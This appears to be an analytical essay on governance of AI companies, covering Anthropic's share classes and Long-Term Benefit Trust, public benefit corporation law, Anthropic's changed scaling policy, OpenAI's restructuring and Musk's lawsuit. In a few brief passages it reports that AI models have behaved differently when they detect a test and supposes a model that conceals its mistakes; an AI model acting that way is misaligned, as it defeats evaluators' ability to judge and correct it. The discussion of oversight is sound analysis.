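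| Class | Main holders | Votes | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | One per share, together 49.9% on general matters | Full economic interest in the company |
| F | Founder LLC, the seven founders' joint company | 50.1% on general matters, from a single share | No economic rights |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes directors who make up a board majority | No economic rights |
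| N | Strategic business partners | None, with certain legal exceptions | Generally converts to Class A if sold to an unrelated party |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No economic rights |

Anthropic's trustees vote their one Class T share as a unit and cannot sell it. They elect three directors by themselves, according to *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026). The other shareholders elect three more, but the founders have 50.1% of that vote and so decide who gets those seats.

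The trust nominates the director for the contested seventh seat, but nobody can appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which Ortutay expects the founders to control. Several news outlets, including NPR, count four of the seven directors as the trust's. That is right if the seventh seat is included, but the trustees can fill only three seats without anyone else's permission.

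Nasdaq normally requires a listed company to have independent directors on its nominating committee, but it exempts "controlled companies". Anthropic qualifies because the trust has so much power over the board. KSL reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. The trust's formal power therefore allows a founder to help decide whether the trust's fourth director can take office.

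According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, Founder LLC gives each of the seven continuing founders one vote, and a majority decides how to use the Class F share. Four founders can therefore decide most shareholder votes, even though the seven together own only about 14% of the company. That estimate is based on Weinberg and Pau's figure of roughly 2% for Dario Amodei's stake and his statement that the founders' stakes are about equal.

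Issuing more shares does not dilute the founders' 50.1%. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO* (2026), it lapses only if a supermajority of founders gives it up, or if fewer than three founders remain for 90 days and another 450 days then pass. The board would later divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms. An outsider who won every contested seat would then normally need two annual elections to replace a majority.

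Anthropic tells investors that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". That may be true of the seven now, but the Class F share also protects them if their views change. An investor who thought they had abandoned safety could not make them return to it.

### Changing or dissolving the trust

In its 2023 account of the trust, Anthropic called it an experiment and declined to recommend it to others. The company included "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the trust gained board seats.

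AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that outsiders could not tell how large those majorities were, and that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The objection was fair at the time, but the listing has since made more of the rules public. They are stricter than the critics feared, though they leave a way around the trustees.

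NPR reports that dissolving the trust requires the approval of all seven founders and a majority vote of voting shareholders. According to The Business Times, once the founders' special share is gone, shareholders need 85% of all Class A shares to take back the trust's seats. The two rules probably cover different periods, with the founders' consent required only while they hold that share. Under the 85% rule, investors with just over 15% of the Class A shares could block that change.

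Until then, any one of the seven founders can block the trust's dissolution, even though four can direct the 50.1% vote. An NDTV opinion column predicts that the seven will stay in ideological lockstep with Dario Amodei, and they have stuck together since leaving OpenAI. If the column is right, the unanimity requirement adds little protection.

### A two-month delay under these rules

Suppose Anthropic's chief executive wants to release a new model, and the trust's three directors want two more months of tests because the model sometimes conceals its mistakes. The three directors elected by the founders want to release it now.

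Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $5.6 billion a month. If the two-month delay cut its revenue by a fifth, it would lose about $2.2 billion. Some $70 billion of its spending commitments fall due within a year, so it would also owe nearly $12 billion during the delay whether or not the model was on sale. It had $132 billion in cash and investments before the listing, so it could afford to wait, and the argument over waiting would be about rivals and the share price.

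The trustees have no vote on the release. They also cannot fire the chief executive, as NDTV Profit points out, because they exercise power only by choosing directors. The board decides on the release, and four votes are enough if every director attends.

| Directors' positions | Vote for delay | Immediate result | What the losing side can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seventh director joins the trust's three | 4–3 | The release waits | The founders must persuade a director or try to dissolve the trust |
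| Seventh director joins the founders' three | 3–4 | The release goes ahead | The trustees need the nominating committee's consent to remove the seventh director |
| Seventh director backs delay, but one of the trust's three does not | 3–4 | The release goes ahead | The trustees can replace their own director and seek another vote |
| Seventh seat is empty | 3–3 | The board makes no decision | Each side tries to fill the seat on its own terms |

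As in the five-person startup, but with far more money involved, a tied vote helps whoever can act without the board. After a 3–3 vote, a chief executive who already has authority to release models can still do so, but a release that needs the board's approval can't go ahead.

The empty seat also affects whom the trustees can nominate. If management can proceed after a tied vote, the founders lose little by rejecting one candidate after another, while the trustees need a fourth vote to stop anything. That would put pressure on the trustees to accept someone the founders like. If a tie delays the decision instead, the founders need the seat filled more than the trustees do.

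Delays in replacing a director also favor release. Suppose a director appointed by the trust votes to release a model, and the trustees take six weeks to agree on a replacement. By the time the new director votes, customers have been using the model for more than a month. The board could withdraw it, but the company would have to break promises to its customers, and any harm the model had already done would remain. Trustees would do better to ask their directors about release standards months before a model is ready.

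If the trust's side won 4–3 and the chief executive refused to comply, the same four directors could dismiss him, though they might not dare. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told worried investors and clients in 2023 that what happened at OpenAI could not happen at Anthropic, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor whom Anthropic had consulted about the trust, told TheWrap she thought it could. Her answer seems better because, although the trust puts an extra step between its members and the chief executive, employees could still threaten to leave.

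Under these rules, the side with the seventh director wins, unless that is the trust's side and the founders are prepared to dissolve the trust. A founder-elected director could also vote against the founders, since directors must use their own judgement rather than follow instructions from the people who elected them.

Anthropic's founders wrote in their letter to investors that they had held back their most capable model until they had satisfactory safeguards, giving up substantial revenue. This is good evidence that the founders will sometimes accept a costly delay, but it doesn't show what the trustees could do if the founders refused one. There seems to be no public case in which the trust has overruled them.

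### What critics say is missing

Tallarita, the Harvard legal scholar, worries about this kind of dispute. He told NPR that the founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee" and neutralise the trust's control. How easily they could do this depends on how Anthropic counts the votes. If the founders' 50.1% counts towards the shareholder majority, the seven founders could do it alone by voting together.

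If it doesn't count, they would need many. Employees hold an estimated $232 billion in equity, about 15% of a company worth $1.5 trillion, and much of it is in options that carry no votes yet. With the founders' 14%, the total is 29% at most. Excluding partners' non-voting shares would raise that figure, but probably not above half, so the alliance would also have to win over outside investors. Employees could matter more if dissolving the trust is one of the limited matters on which their Class E shares carry a vote.

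The possibility of dissolution may influence trustees even if nobody attempts it. Trustees who expect to lose a confrontation have a reason to avoid one, perhaps by settling for a two-week delay when they wanted two months, which would look like agreement to outsiders.

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, is more concerned about what the trustees and directors can find out. He told Ortutay that the trust cannot make everyday decisions and may be unable to remove a majority of the board. In *Berkeley Law professor*, Gadinis (2026) argues that Anthropic does well at writing rules for itself and explaining how it applies them, but is vulnerable when it comes to monitoring failures. He writes that in corporate scandals from Equity Funding in 1973 to FTX in 2022, insiders knew long before outsiders did.

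Anthropic has warned investors that its models have behaved differently when they detect a test, that its monitoring does not cover every deployment, and that it may lose track of its own processes as Claude writes most of its code. A board with four safety-minded directors could still approve a dangerous release because the test results looked fine. The company is working on bringing in an outside evaluator, but the trustees will gain very little if the evaluator reports only to management. A right to receive the reports directly would help them more than another meeting with executives.

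Investors have a different complaint about accountability. In 2023 Anthropic created a board seat to represent its Series C and later investors. But by the time of the listing, according to a columnist in The Business Times, no director answered to the people who had bought shares for the financial return. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, called the design "deviously self-serving" and thought the shares should sell at a much larger discount.

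Much of this is intended. A company can hardly promise to put safety ahead of profit if ordinary shareholders can remove its directors whenever it does so. Anthropic warned investors that its choices might conflict with their financial interests, and they bought the shares anyway. But the complaint does expose a weakness unrelated to returns. By restricting investors' power, the company has left the founders dominant on everything except the trust's seats. If the founders drift from the mission, only the trustees have a formal way to resist, and they can be sure of three votes out of seven.

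The trustees could fill the seventh seat on their own authority, choosing from candidates whom independent directors had checked for competence. This modest change would help a good deal, and the founders would still elect three directors and run the company from day to day.

### Safety committees and competent directors

Fan and Nguyen propose that the law require AI companies to have a board-level safety committee. Anthropic has already created one. According to KSL, its members are Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Anthropic says the trust appointed Narasimhan.

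The best argument for a safety committee is that it makes particular directors responsible for asking about safety. Without one, each director can assume that someone else is reading the test reports. Boeing's board had no committee devoted to aircraft safety until after both 737 MAX crashes, and shareholders later sued the directors for failing to monitor it.

Making the committee mandatory would also reduce some of the competitive pressure. A company that creates one voluntarily is at a disadvantage because it makes decisions more slowly than rivals without one. If every frontier developer must have one, investors cannot avoid it by choosing another developer in the same country.

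A law requiring a safety committee could still produce one that does nothing. The audit committees of companies listed in the US are a better model. By law, they must consist of independent directors, oversee the outside auditor and have the power to hire their own advisers. A safety committee with equivalent powers could commission its own tests and hear directly from the people who ran them. It would also need the power to delay a release until the full board had voted, because otherwise management could go ahead while the committee was still writing its advice.

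Whether a company must have a committee should depend on what it builds. In a five-person firm that sells tests, the committee would have the same three members as the board. A developer training frontier models has enough staff to support a committee, and its mistakes could hurt far more people.

Weiss points out that people often control companies informally, a problem no committee charter can solve. Superstakeholders, the employees and suppliers a company cannot do without, have such control, and so does a founder who has left the board but talks to the staff every day. A startup that considers only board seats when designing its governance will overlook these people.

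Employees with informal control over a company can also protect its mission. If the engineers who know how to deploy a model refuse to do so until the tests are finished, management has to listen, whatever the board has decided. This protection is unreliable because employees may use their influence to defend the mission one year and later use it to defend the value of their shares. Directors can at least find out which employees have this influence and explain a difficult decision to them before it becomes public.

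Weiss also questions whether directors chosen for their commitment to a mission are competent to govern. Someone can understand deceptive AI well without knowing how to read a cash-flow forecast or replace a chief executive. Such a director may miss that a funding contract gives away control, or may fire someone without planning what happens next.

Narasimhan has overseen the approval of more than 35 medicines in a heavily regulated industry, and his experience of judging when evidence is good enough should transfer fairly well to AI. But an AI model, unlike a drug, may behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. A board made up only of experienced executives might trust the test results too readily.

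One director probably won't have every skill the mission needs. On a board of five, one director who understands AI risk and another who has governed a company through a crisis would cover most of them, provided both have agreed to the company's purpose in writing. A board of three has less room, so the founders could pay an experienced company lawyer for a few hours' advice before each important vote.

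### Evidence from foundation-owned firms

Anthropic's trust is new, but for a century or more some companies in northern Europe have had owners with a purpose other than profit. In Denmark, foundations control several of the largest firms, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drug company Novo Nordisk. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns just over a quarter of the drug company's shares but has about three quarters of the votes.

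Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, and his colleagues compared foundation-owned Danish companies with others in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018). The foundation-owned companies replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. This suggests that a company can be well run without profit-seeking owners in control. But part of the difference may come from selection, since founders tend to leave a company to a foundation only after it has succeeded.

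*The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2021), by Henry Hansmann and Thomsen, found that these companies did better financially when the foundation's board kept more distance from the company's managers, for example by having fewer people serve at both the foundation and the company. The finding is a correlation and concerns profits, not safety, but it gives Anthropic a reason to be careful about trustees who later become executives and about founders who help choose the trust's directors.

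The German engineering company Bosch has an arrangement closer to Anthropic's. A charitable foundation owns more than 90% of its shares but has no votes. A separate body holds more than 90% of the votes but has almost no claim on the profits. The people who cast those votes do not get rich from their decisions, which is also true of Anthropic's trustees, but the trustees share control with founders who hold 50.1% of the vote.

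In 2025, Novo Nordisk's foundation disagreed with the company's board about how quickly the board should change after the firm lost ground in the market for weight-loss drugs. The chair and six other directors agreed to leave, and the foundation's own chair took over the board within weeks. The foundation could replace most of the board quickly because it had the votes, whereas Anthropic's trustees can replace three directors. The dispute was commercial, so it doesn't show whether a foundation would give up profit to prevent harm.

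Trustees can also lose sight of the purpose they are meant to protect. In 2002 the charitable trust that controls Hershey, the American chocolate company, tried to sell the company, and many people in the town that depended on it objected. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who could challenge the trustees on behalf of the charity's purpose, went to court to stop the sale, and the trust abandoned it. Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors after consulting the company they are supposed to check, so a few poor appointments could weaken the trust without anyone changing its rules.

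## Commitments written into charters and contracts

Anthropic's trustees and a small startup's mission director both get their power from legal documents, so they can protect a mission only until someone rewrites those documents. The founder who described mission drift on LessWrong advised people to commit to nothing until they have a written commitment, in a contract or something similar, that the company will at least be a public benefit corporation (PBC). The founder also advised them to look for someone else if a co-founder is evasive about it.

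### What a founders' agreement can bind

The advice makes most sense at the start, when someone who hasn't yet left a job can refuse to join and lose little. A year later, the co-founder knows that the same person might have to give up half a company to leave.

A founders' agreement is a contract that founders sign before or soon after they create the company. It can require them to file the charter attached to it before they take outside money. It can also require each founder to vote their shares against removing the company's purpose, and to make anyone who receives those shares sign the same promise. Delaware courts generally enforce such voting agreements.

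A commitment is easier to enforce when it specifies an action and a deadline. Anyone can check whether the founders met a 1 March deadline for filing the charter attached to their agreement, but a promise to "prioritise safety" gives a judge almost no standard to apply. If the founders agree only to discuss public benefit corporation (PBC) status after the first funding round, both remain free to reject it.

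The founders' agreement binds only the people who sign it. Later investors may refuse to invest unless the founders replace it. Founders also can't promise how they will vote as directors, because directors owe the company their honest judgement at the time. And if both founders lose interest in the mission, they can cancel the agreement, so any commitment that has to outlast their interest belongs in the charter.

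Financial compensation is a poor remedy when a founder breaks a promise about the company's mission. Suppose one founder breaks the founders' agreement by helping investors remove the safety purpose, and the company then doubles in value. The other founder's shares have also doubled in value, so a court would struggle to find a loss to compensate. The agreement should therefore let either founder ask a court to order the other to keep the promise.

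Six hours of a lawyer's time at $500 an hour would cost the founders $3,000. They could lose more if they fall out. If one founder left after a year to join a competitor, the others might still need that founder's consent to any change of purpose, and the founder could demand money for agreeing to a sensible one. The founders can avoid this by passing a departing founder's consent right to the mission director.

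Evasiveness in a co-founder is a stronger reason to leave than disagreement. If one co-founder accepts PBC status but rejects a veto share because it would put off the two funds most likely to invest, the other can argue with that reason. A co-founder who agrees in principle at every meeting but never reads the draft will probably still not have signed it when the first investor arrives.

### Five questions for any commitment

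A promise can take forms other than a founders' agreement. To judge a promise in any form, it helps to ask who can enforce or change it, what triggers it, whether anyone can see a breach, and what the remedy is.

An investor side letter, as listed in the table, is a separate contract between the company and one investor. A purpose trust exists to pursue an aim instead of benefiting named people. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is an example.

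| Commitment | Who can enforce it | Who can change it | What triggers it | Can anyone see a breach? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary policy | Usually nobody in court | The company | Events the policy names, as the company judges them | Only if the company publishes enough | Criticism and resignations |
| Founders' agreement | Any founder who signed | All the signatories together | A date or event, such as the first investment | The founders usually can | Court order or damages |
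| Investor side letter | The investor who signed | That investor and the company | Events it names, such as a sale | The investor can, with a right to information | Court order, damages or an agreed buyback |
| PBC status | Stockholders with a large enough holding | The board and a majority of voting shares | Any decision where profit and purpose conflict | Rarely | Court order; directors seldom pay damages |
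| Charter clause with a supermajority or veto share | Stockholders, including the holder of the veto share | Only those with the required votes or consent | An attempt to do what the clause restricts | Yes, if it requires a public filing | A court can cancel the act |
| Purpose trust | Whoever the trust document names | Whoever the trust document names | The trustees' own judgement | Rarely, if the document is private | A court can order trustees to act or replace them |
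| Undertaking to a regulator | The regulator | The regulator and the company together | Events it names, often with advance notice | The regulator can, through reports and meetings | Court order |

One weakness can undo an otherwise sound commitment. For example, a side letter might let a mission-minded investor sue if the company drops its purpose, but the investor can waive that right in return for a better share price. Employees who never knew about the letter wouldn't find out about the waiver.

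A purpose trust depends heavily on who can sue its trustees. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, Anthropic's legal advisers have said that the company and sufficiently large, long-standing groups of its stockholders can sue the trustees. Stockholders have much more reason to sue trustees who hurt the company's profits than to sue trustees who let it do something dangerous and lucrative.

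The size of the required vote determines who can block a change to a charter clause. In the hypothetical startup with two rounds of venture investment, the two founders had about 45% of the votes, or 22.6% each. If removing the purpose takes a simple majority of the shares, the other shareholders can approve it without them. If it takes two-thirds, the founders can block it together but not alone. If it takes 80%, either founder can block it alone, at least until the next round of investment reduces that founder's share of the votes below 20%.

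### What Delaware asks of a public benefit corporation

The founder's minimum was public benefit corporation (PBC) status. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires a PBC's charter to name at least one specific public benefit for directors to balance against the interests of stockholders and of people the company affects.

The law doesn't set how much weight each of the three should get. If two more months of testing would cost stockholders $100 million and slightly reduce the risk of a disaster, directors could reasonably choose either to test or to release. A decision satisfies their duties if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and haven't chosen something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve", a standard that very few decisions would fail.

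Only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue over the balance. At a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares, while 2% of a company worth $1.5 trillion would cost $30 billion. Many Anthropic employees could therefore qualify once they own shares and not just options. At a small startup, a founder who has lost control but still holds 5% could also sue.

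Winning such a lawsuit would be much harder. Under the statute, a company's public benefit doesn't create a duty from its directors to members of the public. A charter can excuse directors from paying damages unless they were disloyal or acted in bad faith, and failing to balance the public benefit against other interests counts as neither if they had no conflict of interest. Owning the company's stock doesn't by itself create such a conflict.

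At least every two years, the company must give stockholders a statement covering its objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, the facts about that progress, and its own assessment of how well it did. It doesn't have to publish the statement. A startup could drop its deception research in January of one year and not have to account for it until December of the next.

Public benefit corporation (PBC) status is fairly easy to drop. Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019) shows that the state still required a two-thirds vote for an ordinary company to become a PBC in 2019. Current law requires no special vote to adopt or drop the status, so the board and a majority of the voting shares can end it, as with other charter amendments. Allbirds did so in 2026 when it moved from shoes into computing, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic's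 massive IPO is a stress test for public benefit corporations*.

Founders can strengthen the standard form by adding a few sentences to the charter. The statute lets them require the company to publish yearly reports and have an outsider certify its progress. They can also require a larger vote to drop the status. Finally, they can provide that failing to balance competing interests may count as disloyalty or bad faith even when directors have no conflict of interest, although directors may be hard to recruit if they risk paying damages themselves.

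### Permission and compulsion

Public benefit corporation status does more to let directors pursue a mission than to make them pursue it. Michael Dorff, a law professor at UCLA, told Head Topics that it is like having a workout buddy, who makes you more likely to go to the gym but can't force you to. Jill Fisch of the University of Pennsylvania pointed out that people disagree about what socially responsible AI means. Anthropic's stated benefit, responsibly developing and maintaining advanced AI for humanity's long-term good, could justify either releasing a model or withholding it.

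Even the extra freedom may be small. Weiss argues that directors of ordinary companies can already spend money on safety if they can plausibly say it will pay off for stockholders in the long run, and courts rarely second-guess them. Stockholders also rarely sue over such spending in Silicon Valley, where investors worry about their reputations.

PBC status makes more difference when someone offers to buy the company. Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gave Ortutay the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much more than advisers thought the company was worth that, in Gadinis's view, the directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they thought he was the wrong person to run it. PBC directors could have weighed that concern against the price. This could help directors of a safety startup who want to refuse a bid from a large AI developer.

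Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) notes that Anthropic's prospectus uses the term "Company Purpose" 42 times but warns investors that the company can't assure them it will achieve that purpose. The warning is normal legal caution and is consistent with the law, which requires directors to balance the purpose against other interests but not to achieve it. Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the trust loses its special shares to someone who doesn't share the mission. Directors would then still have to follow the provisions about the company's public benefit purpose, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI*.

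### Starting as a nonprofit

The legal case for trying a nonprofit first is stronger than the one some advisers give founders, which is that a nonprofit has better incentives. A nonprofit has no stockholders, so its directors owe their duties to its purpose. If they neglect that purpose, the state attorney general can sue on the public's behalf. No outsider can do this under the public benefit corporation (PBC) statute.

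Converting a nonprofit into a for-profit company is also harder than converting a public benefit corporation (PBC) into an ordinary corporation. Delaware doesn't let a nonprofit simply merge into a PBC. The nonprofit can sell its software or transfer its staff to a new company, but its directors have to get fair value for what it gives up, and the attorney general can challenge the deal.

A nonprofit with this protection grows more slowly because it can't sell shares or offer its staff equity, and only a handful of donors can fund expensive AI safety research. Founders might be able to raise $500,000 a year to test models for deception, but probably not $50 million for computers. Attorneys general also have limited time, so they may never notice a five-person nonprofit that quietly turns its research into a software business.

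The nonprofit form suits a team that doesn't yet know whether it has a product. If the team finds one, it can set up a company with the nonprofit as a controlling owner. Founders who already have paying customers would do better with a public benefit corporation and a stronger charter than with a nonprofit they expect to abandon within a year.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required stricter safeguards against theft and misuse if a model reached certain levels of dangerous ability. The original wording, which PC Gamer quotes, also required the company to temporarily pause training more powerful models if it couldn't keep up with the necessary safety procedures.

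In February 2026 Anthropic dropped that general pledge. Anthropic (2026) explained that it often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low. But a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

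Governments had also done less than Anthropic had hoped, and some of the strictest safeguards looked impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". The company wrote that it could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

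Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues mainly from competition. It says that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The company now lists separately what it plans to do regardless of its rivals and what it thinks the whole industry should do.

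Two conditional promises to delay remain. Under one, if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It can stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. For example, if Anthropic had a three-month lead but needed five months to prepare safeguards, the promise would expire before the safeguards were ready.

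The other promise applies if all the competitors with comparable models can make strong arguments for their own safety. Anthropic would then delay until it had matched them. The condition fails if even one competitor falls short, so with five competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of meeting the standard, it holds only about a third of the time (0.8⁵).

Anthropic's difficulty with thresholds is a good argument against the old pledge, and putting the pledge in a charter wouldn't have helped. A judge would have had even more trouble than the company deciding whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Competition is a weaker reason for changing course, because Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too, and a promise to pause matters most when pausing would set a company back. Anthropic also says in the policy that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses while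 others race ahead, has not yet arisen.

The change broke none of the policy's rules. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the trust, which has no veto. Anthropic had made smaller changes before. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter safeguards, it dropped the requirement that they stop sophisticated insiders, arguing that the dangers in question didn't depend much on such people. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that requirements sometimes changed when they became inconvenient, and describes the new version as basically giving up on hard commitments.

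That criticism is fair about delays but omits the improvements. Anthropic must now publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and some of those reports need outside review. In April, it gave the trust the power to request such reviews and approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). Judged by the five questions, a breach became easier to see, but the events that would force Anthropic to stop became much rarer.

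The old pledge may also have misled people about how firm it was. One critic of Anthropic has written that its employees said more than a dozen times that the policy required the company to pause. The employees were probably sincere, but the board could rewrite the policy, and when it did, anyone who had taken a job or turned down another offer because of the pledge had no say.

### How OpenAI's profit caps worked

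OpenAI put more of its promises into legal form than Anthropic did with its scaling policy, but still changed many of them. Its nonprofit charter said that its technology would benefit the public and that it would seek to release the technology openly "when applicable", which left the timing to OpenAI.

OpenAI's 2019 profit caps limited investors' returns to at most 100 times what they had put in. Any profit above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The caps were meant to let OpenAI raise money without giving investors an unlimited incentive to take risks.

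If a company caps returns at 100 times the investment, an investor who puts in $10 million can receive no more than $1 billion. Suppose a careful plan is certain to make that stake worth $600 million, while a reckless plan has a 20% chance of making it worth $5 billion and otherwise leaves nothing. Without the cap, the reckless plan is worth $1 billion on average, so an investor who cares only about the average would choose it. With the cap, the reckless plan is worth only $200 million on average, so the same investor would choose the careful one.

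The cap has no effect at lower values. If all the payoffs in the example were a tenth as large, the reckless plan would be worth $100 million on average and the careful one $60 million, with or without the cap. A limit of 100 times the investment would change few decisions until a company was already enormously successful.

Weiss adds that some investors can earn money that a cap on their shares does not cover, such as Microsoft's income from being OpenAI's supplier and distributor. He also thinks capped investors may resist spending on safety that pays off only in the distant future, since they would receive less of the gain.

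The caps were also easy to remove because the investors who had agreed to them would benefit. Only the nonprofit's directors represented the public, which stood to lose, and those directors also wanted the company to raise money.

### The attorneys general's terms

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed letting its for-profit company run itself, leaving the nonprofit to fund work in health care, education and science. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, could object because OpenAI held charitable assets. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) describes the beneficiaries the attorney general represents in the case as "all of humanity".

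A campaign called Not For Private Gain, supported by leading AI researchers and three Nobel laureates, urged the two attorneys general to step in. In May 2025, OpenAI dropped its plan to remove the nonprofit from control, and in October the attorneys general agreed not to object to a revised version. The table is based on the comparison in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

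| | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Result in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission outrank profit? | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's power over the company | Full control of management | That of a minority shareholder | Appoints all directors, can remove them, and approves safety decisions |
| Who governs AGI | The nonprofit | Not mentioned | The company, subject to the nonprofit's safety powers |
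| Nonprofit's financial share | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Roughly 9% to 19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares if their value rises tenfold |

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires directors of the new public benefit corporation (PBC) to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. This is much stricter than the ordinary PBC rule, which requires directors to balance the two. The nonprofit's safety committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds, and the committee's chair can't sit on the PBC's board.

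The nonprofit holds special Class N shares that let it appoint every director of the public benefit corporation (PBC). It must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a new mission, weaker rights for those shares, or a move of headquarters out of California. The company must publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission, and senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general every quarter. A San Francisco court handles disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

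This agreement does well on all five questions. An official outside the company can enforce it, OpenAI can't change it alone, and the notice rule gives the attorney general three weeks to go to court before a major change takes effect. But notice is weaker than a veto, and the agreement lets the nonprofit's board decide whether to give up its Class N shares. A future attorney general might also care less about enforcing it than the present one does.

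The nonprofit might not use its powers, because nearly the same people sit on both boards. The terms require only two of the nonprofit's directors, including the chair of the safety committee, to stay off the PBC's board, so the others would be supervising themselves. When the deal closed, the committee had four part-time members and no permanent staff. Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control is "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business.

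Other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. That vote would be hard to win without the nonprofit's support. University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* puts Microsoft's stake at 27% and that of other investors and employees at 47%. If every share has one vote and the nonprofit opposes a removal, the others can't reach two-thirds without Microsoft, and even with it they need about 90% of the shares the nonprofit doesn't own.

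The nonprofit's right to extra shares is a more awkward problem. It would receive them if the company's share price rises tenfold within 15 years, from a starting valuation of about $500 billion. The campaign Not For Private Gain worries that this rewards the nonprofit for speed when its committee is supposed to stop unsafe releases. The campaign still calls the outcome a substantial improvement on the original proposal, but a loss compared with what OpenAI had promised earlier.

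One old promise survived in a weaker form. The OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles and not a legal charter, says that OpenAI will stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The attorneys general had the new company adopt these principles. Not For Private Gain notes that the promise would bind the company legally only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, and it isn't.

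All of this enforcement exists because OpenAI's founders started a nonprofit in 2015. If they had started a public benefit corporation, its stockholders could have approved the December 2024 plan, and the attorneys general would have had no charitable assets to protect.

### Why Musk's lawsuit settled so little

Elon Musk, who had donated $38 million to OpenAI's nonprofit, tried to enforce its promises himself by suing in August 2024 for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. He wanted the court to make OpenAI and Microsoft pay the nonprofit up to $150 billion, to remove Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, and to dismantle the for-profit business, according to Michigan Public (2026).

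After a three-week trial in May 2026, a nine-person jury took less than two hours to find that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form (Daily Journal, *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, 2026). The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, though the judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult (Fortune, 2026).

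The verdict therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI broke a promise. OpenAI denied ever promising to remain a nonprofit, and its lawyer argued that Musk gave his money without conditions. A written condition would have made that argument much harder to make.

Time limits can make it hard to sue over mission drift. Elon Musk had three years to sue OpenAI, and the jury found that he knew about the restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). When a company drifts in small steps, each may look too minor to justify a lawsuit, and the deadline for challenging the early steps may have passed by the time the overall change is obvious.

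Donors can make these commitments easier to enforce by paying in instalments. A donor who gives $500,000 over five years could require the directors to confirm in writing, before each payment of $100,000, that the organization's purpose and the share of staff working on it have not changed. If the directors can't sign in the third year, the donor keeps the remaining $300,000 without going to court. If they sign falsely, the donor has a recent, dated statement to sue over.

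### How much a young company should bind

Weiss objects that unusual structures may deter the investors and employees a startup needs, and that this drawback is too great for most AI startups. If 21 funds might invest in a company and each has an independent 15% chance of doing so, the company has a 97% chance of finding at least one investor. If a third of the funds refuse to consider a firm with a binding safety clause, the chance falls to 90%. But for a weaker startup that interests only three funds, losing one would lower the chance from 39% to 28%.

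A startup can benefit from losing funds that won't invest because its directors may put safety first, since those funds would probably have used their vetoes against the mission later. Anthropic has had no trouble raising money despite its unusual structure, but few startups have its bargaining power.

Binding commitments can also make founders' mistakes harder to correct. Anthropic's first scaling policy required tests every three months. The company missed one deadline by three days and later extended the interval to six months, because its teams had to rush to meet the schedule. It could simply revise the policy, but if the interval had been in its charter, the change would have needed a stockholder vote.

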